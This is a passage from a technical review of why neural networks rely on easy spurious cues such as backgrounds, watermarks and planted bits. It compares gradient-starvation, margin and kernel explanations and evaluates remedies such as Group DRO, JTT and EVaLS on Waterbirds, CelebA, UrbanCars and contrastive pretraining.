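| Ordinary | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Logit penalty | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Logit penalty | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

With group labels, the gain on CelebA is about 9 percentage points instead of 43. The penalty helped in all six comparisons, so its benefit does not depend on tuning for the worst group.

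*Gradient Starvation* reports that the penalty also made networks harder to fool with deliberately altered photographs. Accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered ones stayed at about 93%. On altered photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. A network that uses more cues should be harder to fool, but these tests did not measure which cues the networks used.

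### What else the penalty changes

The penalty is a weak test of starvation because it changes several things at once. It lowers the network's confidence, replaces the usual penalty on the weights, and pushes all the margins toward the same value. Any of these changes could improve worst-group accuracy.

The penalty may not even relieve the shortage of gradient. Suppose the easy cue is right in a share λ of the examples, the hard cue is always right, and the network has so far learned only the easy one. Without a penalty, the average pull toward the hard cue is 2λ(1 − λ), as in the analysis of the parity data. With the penalty, the easy cue's logit b settles where

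σ(b) + cb = λ

At that point, each example in which the easy cue is wrong pulls toward the hard cue with strength σ(b) + cb = λ. These examples make up a share 1 − λ of the data, so they contribute λ(1 − λ) to the average pull, and the other examples contribute the same amount. The average pull is again 2λ(1 − λ), whatever the value of c. At a correlation of 95%, it is 0.095 with or without the penalty.

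The penalty does make a difference after the network has learned the hard cue. Ordinary training keeps some weight on the easy cue because the extra confidence lowers the loss. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when every example has the same margin, which the network can achieve using only the hard cue. The penalty could therefore improve accuracy on the conflicting examples without helping the network learn the hard cue faster.

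### Margin maximization

Puli and colleagues base their alternative explanation on this preference for equal margins. They built data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it 90% of the time but is ten times as large. The other 298 coordinates are random noise. Both features are linear, so a preference for simple rules cannot explain why a classifier would choose the less reliable one.

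A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data in which the spurious feature was right only 10% of the time. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the spurious feature was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The classifier had used the spurious feature for most training examples and memorized the noise in the rest.

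Their Theorem 1 shows why the maximum-margin classifier does this. The spurious feature is large, so a small weight on it produces a large margin on all but the k examples in which it is wrong. The classifier can fit those k examples using noise. If it adds a small multiple γ of one such example's noise to its weights, that example's margin rises by about 298γ, while the margin of any other example typically changes by only 17γ in either direction. Fitting the data with the spurious feature and memorized noise takes smaller weights than fitting it mainly with the core feature.

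The theorem holds with high probability if k is less than a tenth of the number of examples, n, the number of coordinates is at least of order k log n, and the spurious feature is large enough. It does not require more weights than examples, a condition researchers often blame for reliance on spurious features.

Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that if there are more training examples than coordinates, a classifier that gives every example the same margin must use only the core feature, because the spurious feature and the noise would make the margins unequal. This explains the logit penalty's effect on these data. A classifier that uses only the core feature can give every example the margin that the penalized loss favors, so no other classifier can have a lower loss. The classifier trained with the logit penalty reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the training data,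 while one trained with a penalty on the weights reached only about 50% at the best penalty setting.

The theory of starvation does not explain this success. Its approximations assume that different examples are nearly orthogonal, but here two examples with the same label and the same spurious value typically have an inner product of about 100. The argument that the penalty separates the features also fails, because 300 weights cannot set 1,000 logits independently.

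However, Puli and colleagues made the spurious feature large so that the classifier would learn it first. Fast early learning and margin maximization therefore favor the same feature in their data. The theorem also describes what happens as training continues indefinitely, so it can explain why a classifier keeps relying on a spurious feature, but not why it learned that feature first.

They suggest that large learning rates and strong weight decay help for the same reason the penalty does. On CelebA, these two settings changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 percentage points. In the best run, the loss was about 0.4 both for examples that fit the spurious correlation and for the others, so the margins were similar. This evidence comes from comparing two runs, which also differed in other ways.

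### Kernel spectra

Kernel explanations use a function, the kernel, that measures how much learning from one example changes the network's answer to another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs that the network learns independently of one another, and each has an eigenvalue κ that determines how fast the network learns it. With squared loss and learning rate η, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where t is training time. A cue that matches a pattern with a large eigenvalue is therefore easy to learn.

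Hermann and colleagues used this approach for two cues of different scale. They asked how much the trained function would change if one cue became slightly larger, and called a network biased if it was more sensitive to the larger cue. Their Theorem 3 states that a linear network is equally sensitive to both at any scale. Theorem 4 finds a difference in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

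difference in sensitivity ∝ a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

Here a is a cue's scale, and μ is the distance of each class from zero, which determines how predictive the cue is. The network favors the cue with the larger product aμ. For cues with predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the network favors the less predictive one if its scale is at least 1.24 times the other's.

The result assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the examples of each class lie almost at a single point. It also uses a quadratic function in place of the ReLU network's true kernel. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the preference but gives little information about its size.

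Theorem 3 is compatible with the two-weight classifier, which is linear and clearly favors the larger cue. On data this concentrated, a linear kernel has only one pattern to learn. Changing a cue's scale can only make that pattern larger or smaller, and the sensitivity measure ignores overall size. The theorem therefore does not imply that both cues contribute equally to the logit.

Hermann and colleagues' experiments found little bias in linear networks, but their cues did not always predict the class. When no linear classifier can separate the classes, the logistic loss has a single minimum, at which the weights cancel any difference in scale. With perfect cues there is no such minimum, and the larger cue keeps its advantage. A linear network's preference for large cues can therefore depend on whether the cues always predict the class.

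*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* drops the assumption that each group of examples lies almost at a point. For a linear network trained with squared loss, it calculates the final weight on the direction of each group. When the groups' averages are at right angles and have length 1, this weight has the size

π/(v + π)

where π is the group's share of the data and v is the variance within groups. Suppose that two groups each hold 45% of the data, and two others, in which the spurious feature is wrong, hold 5% each. With a variance of 1, the weights on the large groups are about 6.5 times those on the small ones. With a variance of 0.01, they are only 1.2 times as large. The preference for the majority's features therefore depends on how much examples vary, even though squared loss does not maximize margins.

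The same paper shows that a strong logit penalty does not remove this preference, so margin maximization is not the only cause. The penalty keeps the logits close to zero, where cross-entropy has nearly the same shape as squared loss. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared loss produces, and a network trained with squared loss can still rely on the spurious feature. Adding the penalty to squared loss does not move the boundary.

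This is compatible with the penalty's success in Puli and colleagues' data. The core feature in that data has the same size in every example, so a classifier can make all the margins equal by using that feature alone. When examples vary within each group, no linear classifier can make the margins exactly equal, and some preference for the common cue remains.

### What existing experiments can distinguish

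The best evidence for gradient starvation comes from the parity and staircase experiments. In both, the delay in learning the core feature roughly matched the loss of gradient, as we would expect if a shortage of gradient caused the delay.

The comparison between the two arrangements of the moons also supports gradient starvation as the cause. Shifting the points slightly hardly changes the first gradients or the kernel, but it determines whether the horizontal coordinate alone can fit every example. The network learned the vertical coordinate only when the horizontal one could not. An explanation based only on early gradients would not predict such a large difference. Margin maximization might, because the shift also changes whether a straight boundary can fit the data.

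But a network can neglect a cue without any shortage of gradient. In the slab theorem and in the proof about gradient descent in *The Rich and the Simple*, every example contributes fully to the gradient throughout training, and an early imbalance between the cues is enough to make the network neglect one of them.

The preference doesn't require cross-entropy either. Hermann and colleagues trained some of their networks on bird photographs with squared loss, and those networks relied more on the bird when the researchers shrank the background or removed its color. This counts against explanations that depend on cross-entropy, but not against starvation in the broad sense, because squared loss also leaves no gradient once the network fits the examples.

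The results on noisy LMS-7 look much like those of Puli and colleagues. In both, the network used the easy cue for most examples and memorized the others, even though a perfect cue was available. The similarity does not show that the cause was the same, because the slabs are also nonlinear and may have received little gradient from the start.

Removing the easy cue does not distinguish between the four explanations, because they all predict that a network will rely more on other cues when its preferred one is gone. For example, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, removed the smoothest variations from images of textures such as fabrics and tissue samples. The networks then relied more on fine detail, and accuracy rose by up to 10%.

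### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A more direct test would keep both cues and control the pulls. Researchers could train one network on dominoes in which the digit is uninformative and record the average pull of the examples at each step. They could then train a second network, from the same initial weights, on dominoes in which both halves indicate the label. Rescaling the second network's pulls to match the recorded average at each step would prevent a shortage of gradient.

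In the classifier with two weights, this would restore the hard cue completely. At time 15.2, the hard cue would contribute 2.6, as it does alone, but the easy cue would contribute nine times as much, so the classifier would still follow the easy cue whenever the two conflicted. In the dominoes, researchers would therefore need to measure how much the vehicle changes the logit and how well a decoder can read the vehicle, instead of relying on accuracy.

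If the vehicle's contribution recovered, starvation would be the main reason that networks learn less about the vehicle when a digit is present. If it didn't recover, the digit must interfere in some other way, for example by taking over the hidden units early in training. The answer could differ between datasets, because the slab theorem suggests that matching the pulls would not help with slabs, while the parity results suggest that it would remove much of the delay.

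The logit penalty could also provide a sharper test on slab data. In LSN, the linear coordinate is always −1 or 1, so a network can give every example the same margin without using the slab. In LMS-5, the linear coordinate ranges from 0.1 to 1 in size, so a straight boundary gives some examples ten times the margin of others. If the penalty works by evening out the margins, it shouldn't affect whether networks use the slab in LSN, but it might lead them to use the slabs in LMS-5. Networks could also even out the margins in LMS-5 without the slabs, by responding more steeply near the threshold of the linear coordinate, so a negative result there would be harder to interpret than a positive one.

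## Do the conclusions and the remedies hold for natural images?

Researchers usually check results from dominoes on two more natural-looking datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds is also a composite, made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto land or water scenes from another. Both cues come from real photographs, but the dataset's makers chose how often they go together. Bird and background conflict in 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%), and the smallest of the four bird-background groups has 56 images.

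CelebA consists of unedited photographs of celebrities. In the hair-color task, gender is the spurious feature, and nobody set its correlation with hair color. Kirichenko and colleagues give the shares as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men.

These shares make gender a very different cue from the digit in a domino. Labeling every woman blond and every man non-blond is right for only 55% of the photographs, while labeling everyone non-blond is right for 85%. Gender only changes how likely blond hair is, from about 24% for women to 2% for men, so it cannot replace hair color as the basis for an answer. Networks have difficulty with blond men partly because blond hair is the rarer class.

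### Birds with and without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background. They tested each network on all four combinations of bird type and background, and on the same birds against plain gray.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on gray |
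|---|---|---|
| Background uninformative (50%) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The correlation between bird and background greatly reduced accuracy on images with backgrounds. When birds were shown against plain gray, it changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so these networks recognized birds about as well as a network trained with uninformative backgrounds. The correlation mainly affected how much weight the networks gave to each cue.

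The Waterbirds network could classify birds on gray backgrounds without a new last layer. By contrast, the network trained on dominoes with a perfect correlation showed no sign of having learned about vehicles.

In the last row of the table, a network trained without backgrounds lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared, although it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower performance by themselves, so a drop alone does not show that a network learned the correlation. The network trained with uninformative backgrounds is therefore the better comparison, and the 95% correlation lowers performance by 18 points relative to it.

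Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a complete Waterbirds image is close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the simple models in earlier sections, in which each cue adds a fixed amount to the logit.

All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds, so they may have learned most of their bird features before training on Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues report that networks starting from random weights fail to learn the bird at all on this dataset. They also found that pretraining made networks far less sensitive to the spurious half of a domino, whether that half was easy or hard and even at high correlations. Waterbirds therefore shows that a background can dominate the decision of a network that has already learned bird features, but not whether a background would stop a network from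 learning them.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the distracting cue. Again, the network could identify the background when there was no bird, but did poorly when the two conflicted. This suggests that the two cues are fairly close in difficulty for a pretrained network. If the background were much easier than the bird, as the digit is easier than the truck, the reversed task should have caused little trouble. The correlation alone may be enough to make either cue a distraction.

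### Comparison with an ideal classifier

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on 1,200 images in the style of Waterbirds and compared them with an ideal classifier. The networks were too sensitive to the background.

They found the same pattern on CelebA with a different task. The core label was "Attractive" and the other cue was smiling. The photographs were natural, but the correlation was artificial, because they selected photographs so that smiling matched the label to a chosen degree. As smiling became more predictive, the networks did much better on faces where smiling and the label agreed and much worse on faces where they conflicted. The ideal classifier changed far less.

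The ideal classifier has an advantage in this comparison because its calculation uses only how often each cue matches the label, not how hard the cue is to recognize. Suppose a network recognizes the type of bird in only 75% of images. Even if the bird matches the label 99% of the time, the network's identification of it will match only about 75% of the time. A background that the network recognizes correctly, and that matches the label 90% of the time, is then the better guide whenever the two disagree. With 1,200 images and random initial weights, a network may well recognize birds this poorly. The background is still the more available cue in that case, but failing to recognize a cue is a different problem from recognizing it and giving it too little weight.

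Their experiments with altered images are stronger evidence that particular image properties matter. They made the bird larger or smaller, removed up to eight cells of a three-by-three grid around it, turned the background gray, blurred it, or added noise. For each kind of change they trained at least 500 networks. Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger and when the background was partly missing, gray, blurred or noisy.

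The result of enlarging the bird is hard to interpret, because a larger bird is easier to see and also hides more of the background. Removing parts of the background or its color leaves the bird unchanged, so those results show an effect of the background. Similar effects appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when only a new last layer was trained. The earlier layers were fixed and could not learn less about birds, so the background must have affected how the last layer weighted information that was already there.

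### Cues that overlap or are hard to define

An experimenter can black out one half of a domino and leave the other intact, but hair and the cues to gender overlap in a photo of a face, so no mask can remove one without disturbing the other. The label can also depend on the cue that researchers call spurious. People who judged whether a face was attractive saw the whole face, and a smile may have influenced them. If it did, the smile is a partly valid cue for a network to use.

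Qiu and colleagues raise this problem for CivilComments and another text collection, MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral toward another, and negation words are the spurious feature. Deleting a "not" can change the sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer. Some labels in these collections are ambiguous even to human annotators, so no network could learn the core feature perfectly. Qiu and colleagues found that training on such data follows varied patterns that nobody fully understands, and they question whether these collections are suitable for studying spurious correlations.

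They did look in more natural images for one finding from constructed data, that a network's units separate into a core group and a spurious group. On Waterbirds, a retrained last layer gave large weights to 135 units for the bird and 72 for the background, and 6 units were in both groups. On CelebA, it gave large weights to 149 units for hair and 134 for gender, and 12 were in both. Removing the shared units reduced accuracy only slightly.

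These overlaps are about as small as chance would produce. The last layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. Random selections of 149 and 134 units would share about 10, and selections of 135 and 72 would share about 5. The counts therefore do not show that training sorted the units into separate groups, the way it did in the parity network.

### When removing the easy cue raises accuracy

In noisy LMS-7, networks would have done better on ordinary test data without the easy cue. Şirin and colleagues report a similar effect in photographs and scans that were not designed to produce it, which makes the LMS-7 result harder to dismiss as a product of how the dataset was constructed.

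Şirin and colleagues studied tasks in which fine, repeated patterns matter more than an object's outline, such as identifying tissue types, fabrics or kinds of ground. They used a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from smooth to fine. The smoothest component is the average level of each color channel, and the next few describe gradual changes such as shading. The researchers removed progressively more of the smooth components from both the training and test images, and trained a new network at each step.

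Accuracy rose on all the tasks that depend mainly on texture. A ResNet-50 that sorted slides of colorectal tissue into 14 classes went from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where the shape of an object matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

They also measured how much networks depended on each component by removing one at a time from the test images. The smoothest component accounted for 28% of accuracy on the ground images and 24% on the tissue slides. When they shrank the images to a quarter of their original width and height, these figures rose to 47% and 35%.

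The networks had therefore relied heavily on information they could do better without. Shah and colleagues obtained the same result with slabs, but the explanation is less certain here. Average color in a tissue slide may vary with staining or lighting. Removing it could help by discarding this irrelevant variation, even if color had never competed with texture during training. Researchers could separate these possibilities by training a network on the smooth components alone and measuring how well it predicts the label.

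The pattern was weaker where shape and texture both matter. On galaxy and satellite images, removing the smooth components lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images by about 1% but raised it on corrupted images by 3 to 7%. Şirin and colleagues also used NICO++, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by setting, such as grass, rock or water. They trained networks on four settings and tested them on another. Removing the smooth components improved accuracy in the new setting by 8% in one case and 4% in another. As with the cows on grass, the networks had partly learned the appearance of the setting.

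### More than two cues

A domino has only two cues, so a network that stops using one can only use the other. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested what happens when there are more. The images in their UrbanCars dataset are also composites, each with a car in the center, a background and a second object to the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. City cars usually appear in an alley or at a crosswalk, next to something like a fire hydrant, and country cars usually appear on a forest or field road, next to something like a cow.

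The background and the extra object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. Li and colleagues compared accuracy on images that follow the training proportions with accuracy on images where one or both of these spurious cues don't match the car.

With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on images in the training proportions. It fell by 15.3 points when the background was misleading, by 11.2 when the object was, and by 69.2 when both were. The combined drop is far larger than the sum of the other two, as would occur if the cues' contributions to the logit were added together. If the car contributes 3 and the background and object 2 each, the network is right when one of the two is misleading (3 + 2 − 2 = 3) but wrong when both are (3 − 2 − 2 = −1). A test that reverses one cue at a time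 can therefore greatly underestimate how much accuracy falls when both are reversed.

Several remedies made networks rely less on one spurious cue but more on the other. Group DRO, for example, uses labels for the spurious feature to give more weight to the group with the highest loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no such labels for training. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. The table shows how many points each method's accuracy fell from its accuracy in the training proportions.

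| Training method on UrbanCars | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
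| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO worked well on both cues only when it had labels for both. On the hardest images, every method in the table, including the partial remedies, lost less accuracy than ordinary training did. The logit penalty from the theory of gradient starvation reduced that drop to 36.1 points, though it barely changed reliance on the background.

The last row shows Li and colleagues' own method. It trains several last layers, each on images with one spurious cue altered, for instance by swapping the background. Another classifier estimates which kind of change an image shows and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to know the spurious cues in advance.

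Li and colleagues also found an unplanned spurious cue in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. The researchers pasted a similar watermark onto every validation image to make a test set called ImageNet-W. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes but rose by 40 points on cartons.

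Without the watermark, the network recognized only 48% of cartons. The watermark may have kept it from learning what cartons look like, or cartons may be hard to recognize anyway. Comparing this network with one trained on cartons without watermarks would help distinguish between these explanations.

Reducing reliance on one cue can increase reliance on another, but this trade-off was much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, and the evidence for it was less clear. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, while the advantage that a watermark gave to cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this increase amounts to three images. Reliance on the background changed by half a point. These experiments retrained only the last layer, which may have limited the changes.

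### Remedies that depend on learning the easy cue first

JTT is one of several methods that exploit simplicity bias. If a network learns the spurious feature first, the images it misclassifies early in training should be those in which that feature predicts the wrong label, and a second round of training can emphasize them. On ordinary dominoes, a network that uses only the digit misclassifies exactly those images.

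Qiu and colleagues tested how well such methods find the conflicting images. They used the Jaccard score, which is the number of images in both the selected set and the true set divided by the number in either. A perfect match scores 1. The methods did well where the spurious feature was much easier than the core one, as in the parity data, but poorly on staircase data with a limited number of examples. They also failed on the harder dominoes, which pair vehicles (spurious) with cats and dogs (core). On both of these datasets, the score stayed below 0.5 no matter when the researchers stopped training the first network.

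A hard spurious feature causes trouble because the first network also misclassifies ordinary images when it misreads that feature. Suppose 50 of 1,000 such dominoes are conflicting, and the first network judges only by the vehicle but recognizes it only 80% of the time. It misclassifies 190 of the 950 ordinary images and 40 of the 50 conflicting ones. The selected set then has 230 images, 40 of them conflicting, and the Jaccard score is 40/240, or 0.17. Emphasizing this set mostly emphasizes ordinary images whose vehicles are hard to recognize.

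The second round of training then lowered accuracy. On the harder dominoes, the methods that rely on early mistakes reached an accuracy of 39% to 58%, compared with 69% for ordinary training. Last-layer retraining, which does not depend on the order of learning, did better than ordinary training on the same dominoes.

A related problem on UrbanCars is that a network's mistakes reveal different cues at different points in training. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced test images and the extra object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were near 71%. The mistakes therefore reveal mainly the background at first and more about the object later, so no single stopping point would reveal both cues well. This explains why the two versions of JTT in the table help with different cues.

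Fazla and Hashemi (2026) present a newer method in this family in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They tracked a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds and found that the logits for backgrounds settled much sooner than those for birds. In their method, one network learns the spurious feature, with extra weight on the images that are easiest for it to learn, and a second network then learns what the first one missed. They use the two networks' losses to score the difficulty of each image's background and of its bird, then use both scores to choose a small training set. An ordinary network trained on the chosen 10% of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than before.

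Their theory also indicates when such methods should work. Let α be the share of images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let βₛ and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. If

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

then there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below log 2 for images in which the features agree and above it for images in which they conflict. The loss alone would then separate the groups. At a correlation of 95%, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75%, it has to be twice as strong. If the two are equally strong, the condition fails at any correlation below 100%, and the theorem promises nothing. The harder dominoes, with two halves of more similar difficulty, may be such a case. The proof assumes a very wide network whose weights hardly move, so these thresholds are only a guide for real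 ones.

### Training networks to differ

Diversity training, which Teney and colleagues tried on their collages, rewards networks for differing from one another and does not assume that the spurious feature is learned first. The method in *Agree to Disagree* trains a second network to classify the training images correctly while disagreeing with the first network on unlabeled images. When the digit and the photograph in the training dominoes are perfectly correlated, a second network that is not allowed to follow the digit has to use the photograph.

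This reasoning holds only when there are just two cues. In UrbanCars, a second network could avoid the background by switching to the extra object, as Group DRO did when it had labels only for the background. More networks might cover more cues, but not necessarily evenly, as the collages showed.

Disagreement is also informative only if the unlabeled images include some with conflicting cues. Such images are easy to make by shuffling the halves of dominoes, but they may be rare in a natural collection. Choosing among the trained networks then requires either labeled images with conflicting cues or knowledge of which cue is right.

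### Remedies compared on three benchmarks

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes EVaLS, a method that uses no labels for the spurious feature at any stage. It retrains the last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images in each class. It then splits other images into sets in which the link between label and spurious feature seems to differ, and chooses settings that give good accuracy on the set where accuracy is lowest. The table compares worst-group accuracy for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Many of the figures for Waterbirds and CelebA come from earlier papers.

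| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Retraining and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |

All the remedies do much better than ordinary training, so in this sense they transfer from constructed data. But their ranking differs between datasets. Group DRO is best on CelebA and worst of the four on UrbanCars, where one of the two spurious cues had no labels.

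A method's gains do not always come from the mechanism that inspired it. Qiu and colleagues found that methods based on early mistakes were poor at identifying the conflicting examples in the real datasets they tested. They also cite earlier findings that balancing the classes works about as well on such data as more elaborate methods. This is plausible for CelebA, where blond people make up 15% of the photographs, so giving both classes equal weight more than triples the weight of blond men without using gender labels. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on CelebA for a method that only discards images until all four groups are the same size.

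The results also depend heavily on the setup. On UrbanCars images where both spurious cues are misleading, Li and colleagues' figures imply an accuracy of about 56% for the better version of JTT and 45% for last-layer retraining with labels for both cues. Ghaznavi and colleagues report nearly 80% for each method on its worst group. These gaps between papers are larger than most differences between methods in the table.

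Ghaznavi and colleagues then returned to dominoes to study several cues in a controlled setting. The upper half of each image is a CIFAR-10 photograph, which defines the label, and the lower half is a red or green item. The item's type (digit or clothing) matches the label in 75% of the training images, and they varied how often its color does. When last-layer retraining had labels for the type but not the color, it did much worse than with labels for both, particularly when color was highly predictive. It also did worse than EVaLS, which had labels for neither. A constructed dataset can therefore reproduce the failure seen in UrbanCars, provided that it contains more than one spurious cue.

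EVaLS chooses its settings using two sets of data that need to differ in their share of conflicting examples. On the datasets with a spurious correlation, the shares differed by 28.7 percentage points on average. For the rarer class in CivilComments, they differed by only 0.8 points, so the sets gave no useful basis for choosing. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore restrict the method to data with a clear spurious correlation, but a user without labels for the spurious feature may find it hard to verify that the data has one.

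## Do the conclusions hold for large pretrained models?

Large models rarely learn a new task from random weights. Developers first pretrain them on a broad collection of images or text, and then often fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for one task. Before fine-tuning, a model may already have learned a cue that it would have learned slowly from random weights. For example, the ImageNet-pretrained networks had probably learned to recognize birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Similarly, a network trained from random weights learns the digit in a domino more easily than the photograph, but a network that has already seen a million photographs might learn the photograph first. Researchers therefore have to measure again which cue is easier whenever the starting weights change.

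An easy cue could interfere at several stages, and each calls for a different comparison:

- **During pretraining**, it could keep the model from learning the hard cue at all. Testing this takes a second model, pretrained on the same data without the easy cue.
- **During fine-tuning**, it could displace a cue that the model already had. The comparison is with a copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned on data in which the easy cue is uninformative.
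- **In the finished model**, both cues may be present, with one having more influence on the answer. Changing one cue at a time measures this, but does not reveal which stage of training caused it.

The tests of CLIP on polar bears and other animals used a model that was already trained, and nobody had controlled how often polar bears appeared on snow in its training data. The tests therefore cannot separate the effect of how predictive a background is from the effect of how easy it is to learn.

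### Planted cues in contrastive pretraining

Contrastive learning is a common way to pretrain image networks without labels. A program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping it and changing its colors. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, z, and has to pick out the view's partner from all the other views in the batch. For a view i with partner j, the loss is

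−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, the sum covers every view except i itself, and τ is a setting called the temperature. This is cross-entropy again, with the partner as the correct class. Anything that the two views share can help identify the partner, so cues can compete here just as they do when a network learns from labels.

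Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, planted such cues and pretrained networks with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. In one dataset, they gave each image extra channels containing a random number in binary form, with the same value at every pixel. Cropping and recoloring changed only the image's own channels, so both views of an image carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 of these bits were enough to make a ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) ignore the photograph completely. A few bits had a similar effect on MNIST and ImageNet, and changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent it.

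The number of bits determines how predictive the planted cue is. Suppose a network has to pick the right image out of 1,024 using only the bits. With 5 bits there are only 32 possible values, so about 32 images share each one, and the network is right about 3% of the time. With 10 bits it is right 63% of the time, and with 15 bits 98%. A 15-bit cue is almost as predictive as the digit in the original dominoes, and far easier to read than a photograph.

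Larger batches would make the bits less sufficient, but Chen and colleagues found that the batch must double with each added bit to have the same effect, so 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images.

Chen and colleagues made another dataset in which both cues were handwritten digits that differed only in size. They placed two digits on a blank canvas, kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other. After pretraining a ResNet-18, they trained a linear decoder to read digits of each size. The table gives the decoder's accuracy on the small digit.

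| Size of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

This is strong evidence of suppression during pretraining. The small digit never changed, and the network learned it well when the other digit was equally small. But when the other digit was large, at a temperature of 0.2, the small digit was barely more decodable than in an untrained network. The large digit remained at least 97% decodable throughout.

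Comparing the two temperatures also helps test whether gradient starvation is the cause. Each batch had 1,024 images, so every view had 2,046 wrong candidates. At a temperature of 0.2, even a perfect match gets a probability of only about 7% if the other representations are at right angles to it, so each example keeps more than 90% of its pull. At 0.05, the probability can approach 100% and the pull can fade. If fading pulls were the main cause, the network should have learned the small digit less well at 0.05, but it learned it much less well at 0.2. The gradient can still vanish at 0.2, because cosine similarity is flat at its maximum and the effects of the other images can balance out. That would not be gradient starvation, because the network would still be far from confident.

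Chen and colleagues also copied a digit onto nine places in each ImageNet photograph and varied how many distinct digits they used. As the number rose, SimCLR's representation became better for recognizing digits and much worse for recognizing objects. A ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels hardly lost any accuracy on these images, so the decline was not just due to the digits covering up the objects. The digits had nothing to do with the labels, however, so this result does not show that labels protect a network from suppression.

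*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows theoretically why the contrastive loss alone does not determine which cues a network learns. For images made from several independent features, one network can reach the lowest possible loss while distinguishing the values of a given feature, and another can reach it while suppressing that feature, meaning that its representations are distributed in the same way whatever the feature's value. The proof concerns the limit of very many wrong candidates and allows the network to be any function, so it does not show which solution training will find.

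Researchers deal with known easy cues by altering the training data so that the cues no longer help. For example, SimCLR trains a network to match crops of the same photograph. These crops usually have similar colors, so the network can match them by color, and it learns much less about objects unless the colors are altered at random. This method works only for cues that researchers have already identified.

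The pretraining task also matters. The random bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This is probably because the bits help identify an image but not reconstruct it, so the network still has to learn about the image itself.

### Trifeature images in pairs

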